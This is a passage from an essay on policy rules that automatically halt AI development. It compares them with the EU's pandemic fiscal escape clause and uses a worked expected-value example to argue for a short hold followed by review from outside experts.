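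An automatic halt to AI development could go wrong in similar ways. A test that turned out to measure memorised answers might set it off. The halt might also withhold a model that defenders needed to find flaws in their own software, or give the lead to a rival with worse safeguards. A developer that foresees these outcomes will ask for a trigger that is almost impossible to reach, and the rule may then protect less than a flexible one would.

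These are good reasons to be careful about what a rule makes automatic, but weaker reasons to leave the decision to the party that bears the burden. In March 2020, in response to the pandemic, the Commission and the Council activated a general escape clause that let every EU country borrow more. It stayed in force through 2023. In May 2023, 16 of the 27 members were technically in breach of the deficit or debt limits, and the EU opened no new procedures. The exception applied to every member and responded to an event outside any government's control, so no country could obtain it simply by deciding that compliance was inconvenient.

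A rule can also begin with a mild response and leave the drastic one to a later decision. Suppose a trigger is a false alarm four times out of five, and a year's halt costs 100 and averts harm of 200 if the danger is real. Halting every time has an expected benefit of 40, which does not justify the cost. Suppose instead that each firing starts a 60-day hold costing 15, and outside reviewers order the full halt only if they find that the danger is real. The expected cost falls to 15 + 0.2 × 100 = 35, which is less than the expected benefit of 40, so the rule is worth having.

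The calculation assumes that the reviewers are right, that the harm won't occur before they answer, and that the developer can't end the hold itself. If the reviewers miss half of the real dangers, the expected benefit falls to 20 and the expected loss to 25, so the rule does more harm than good. The quality of the outside reviewers' judgement therefore matters as much as the default, and few people outside the companies can yet judge AI models well.
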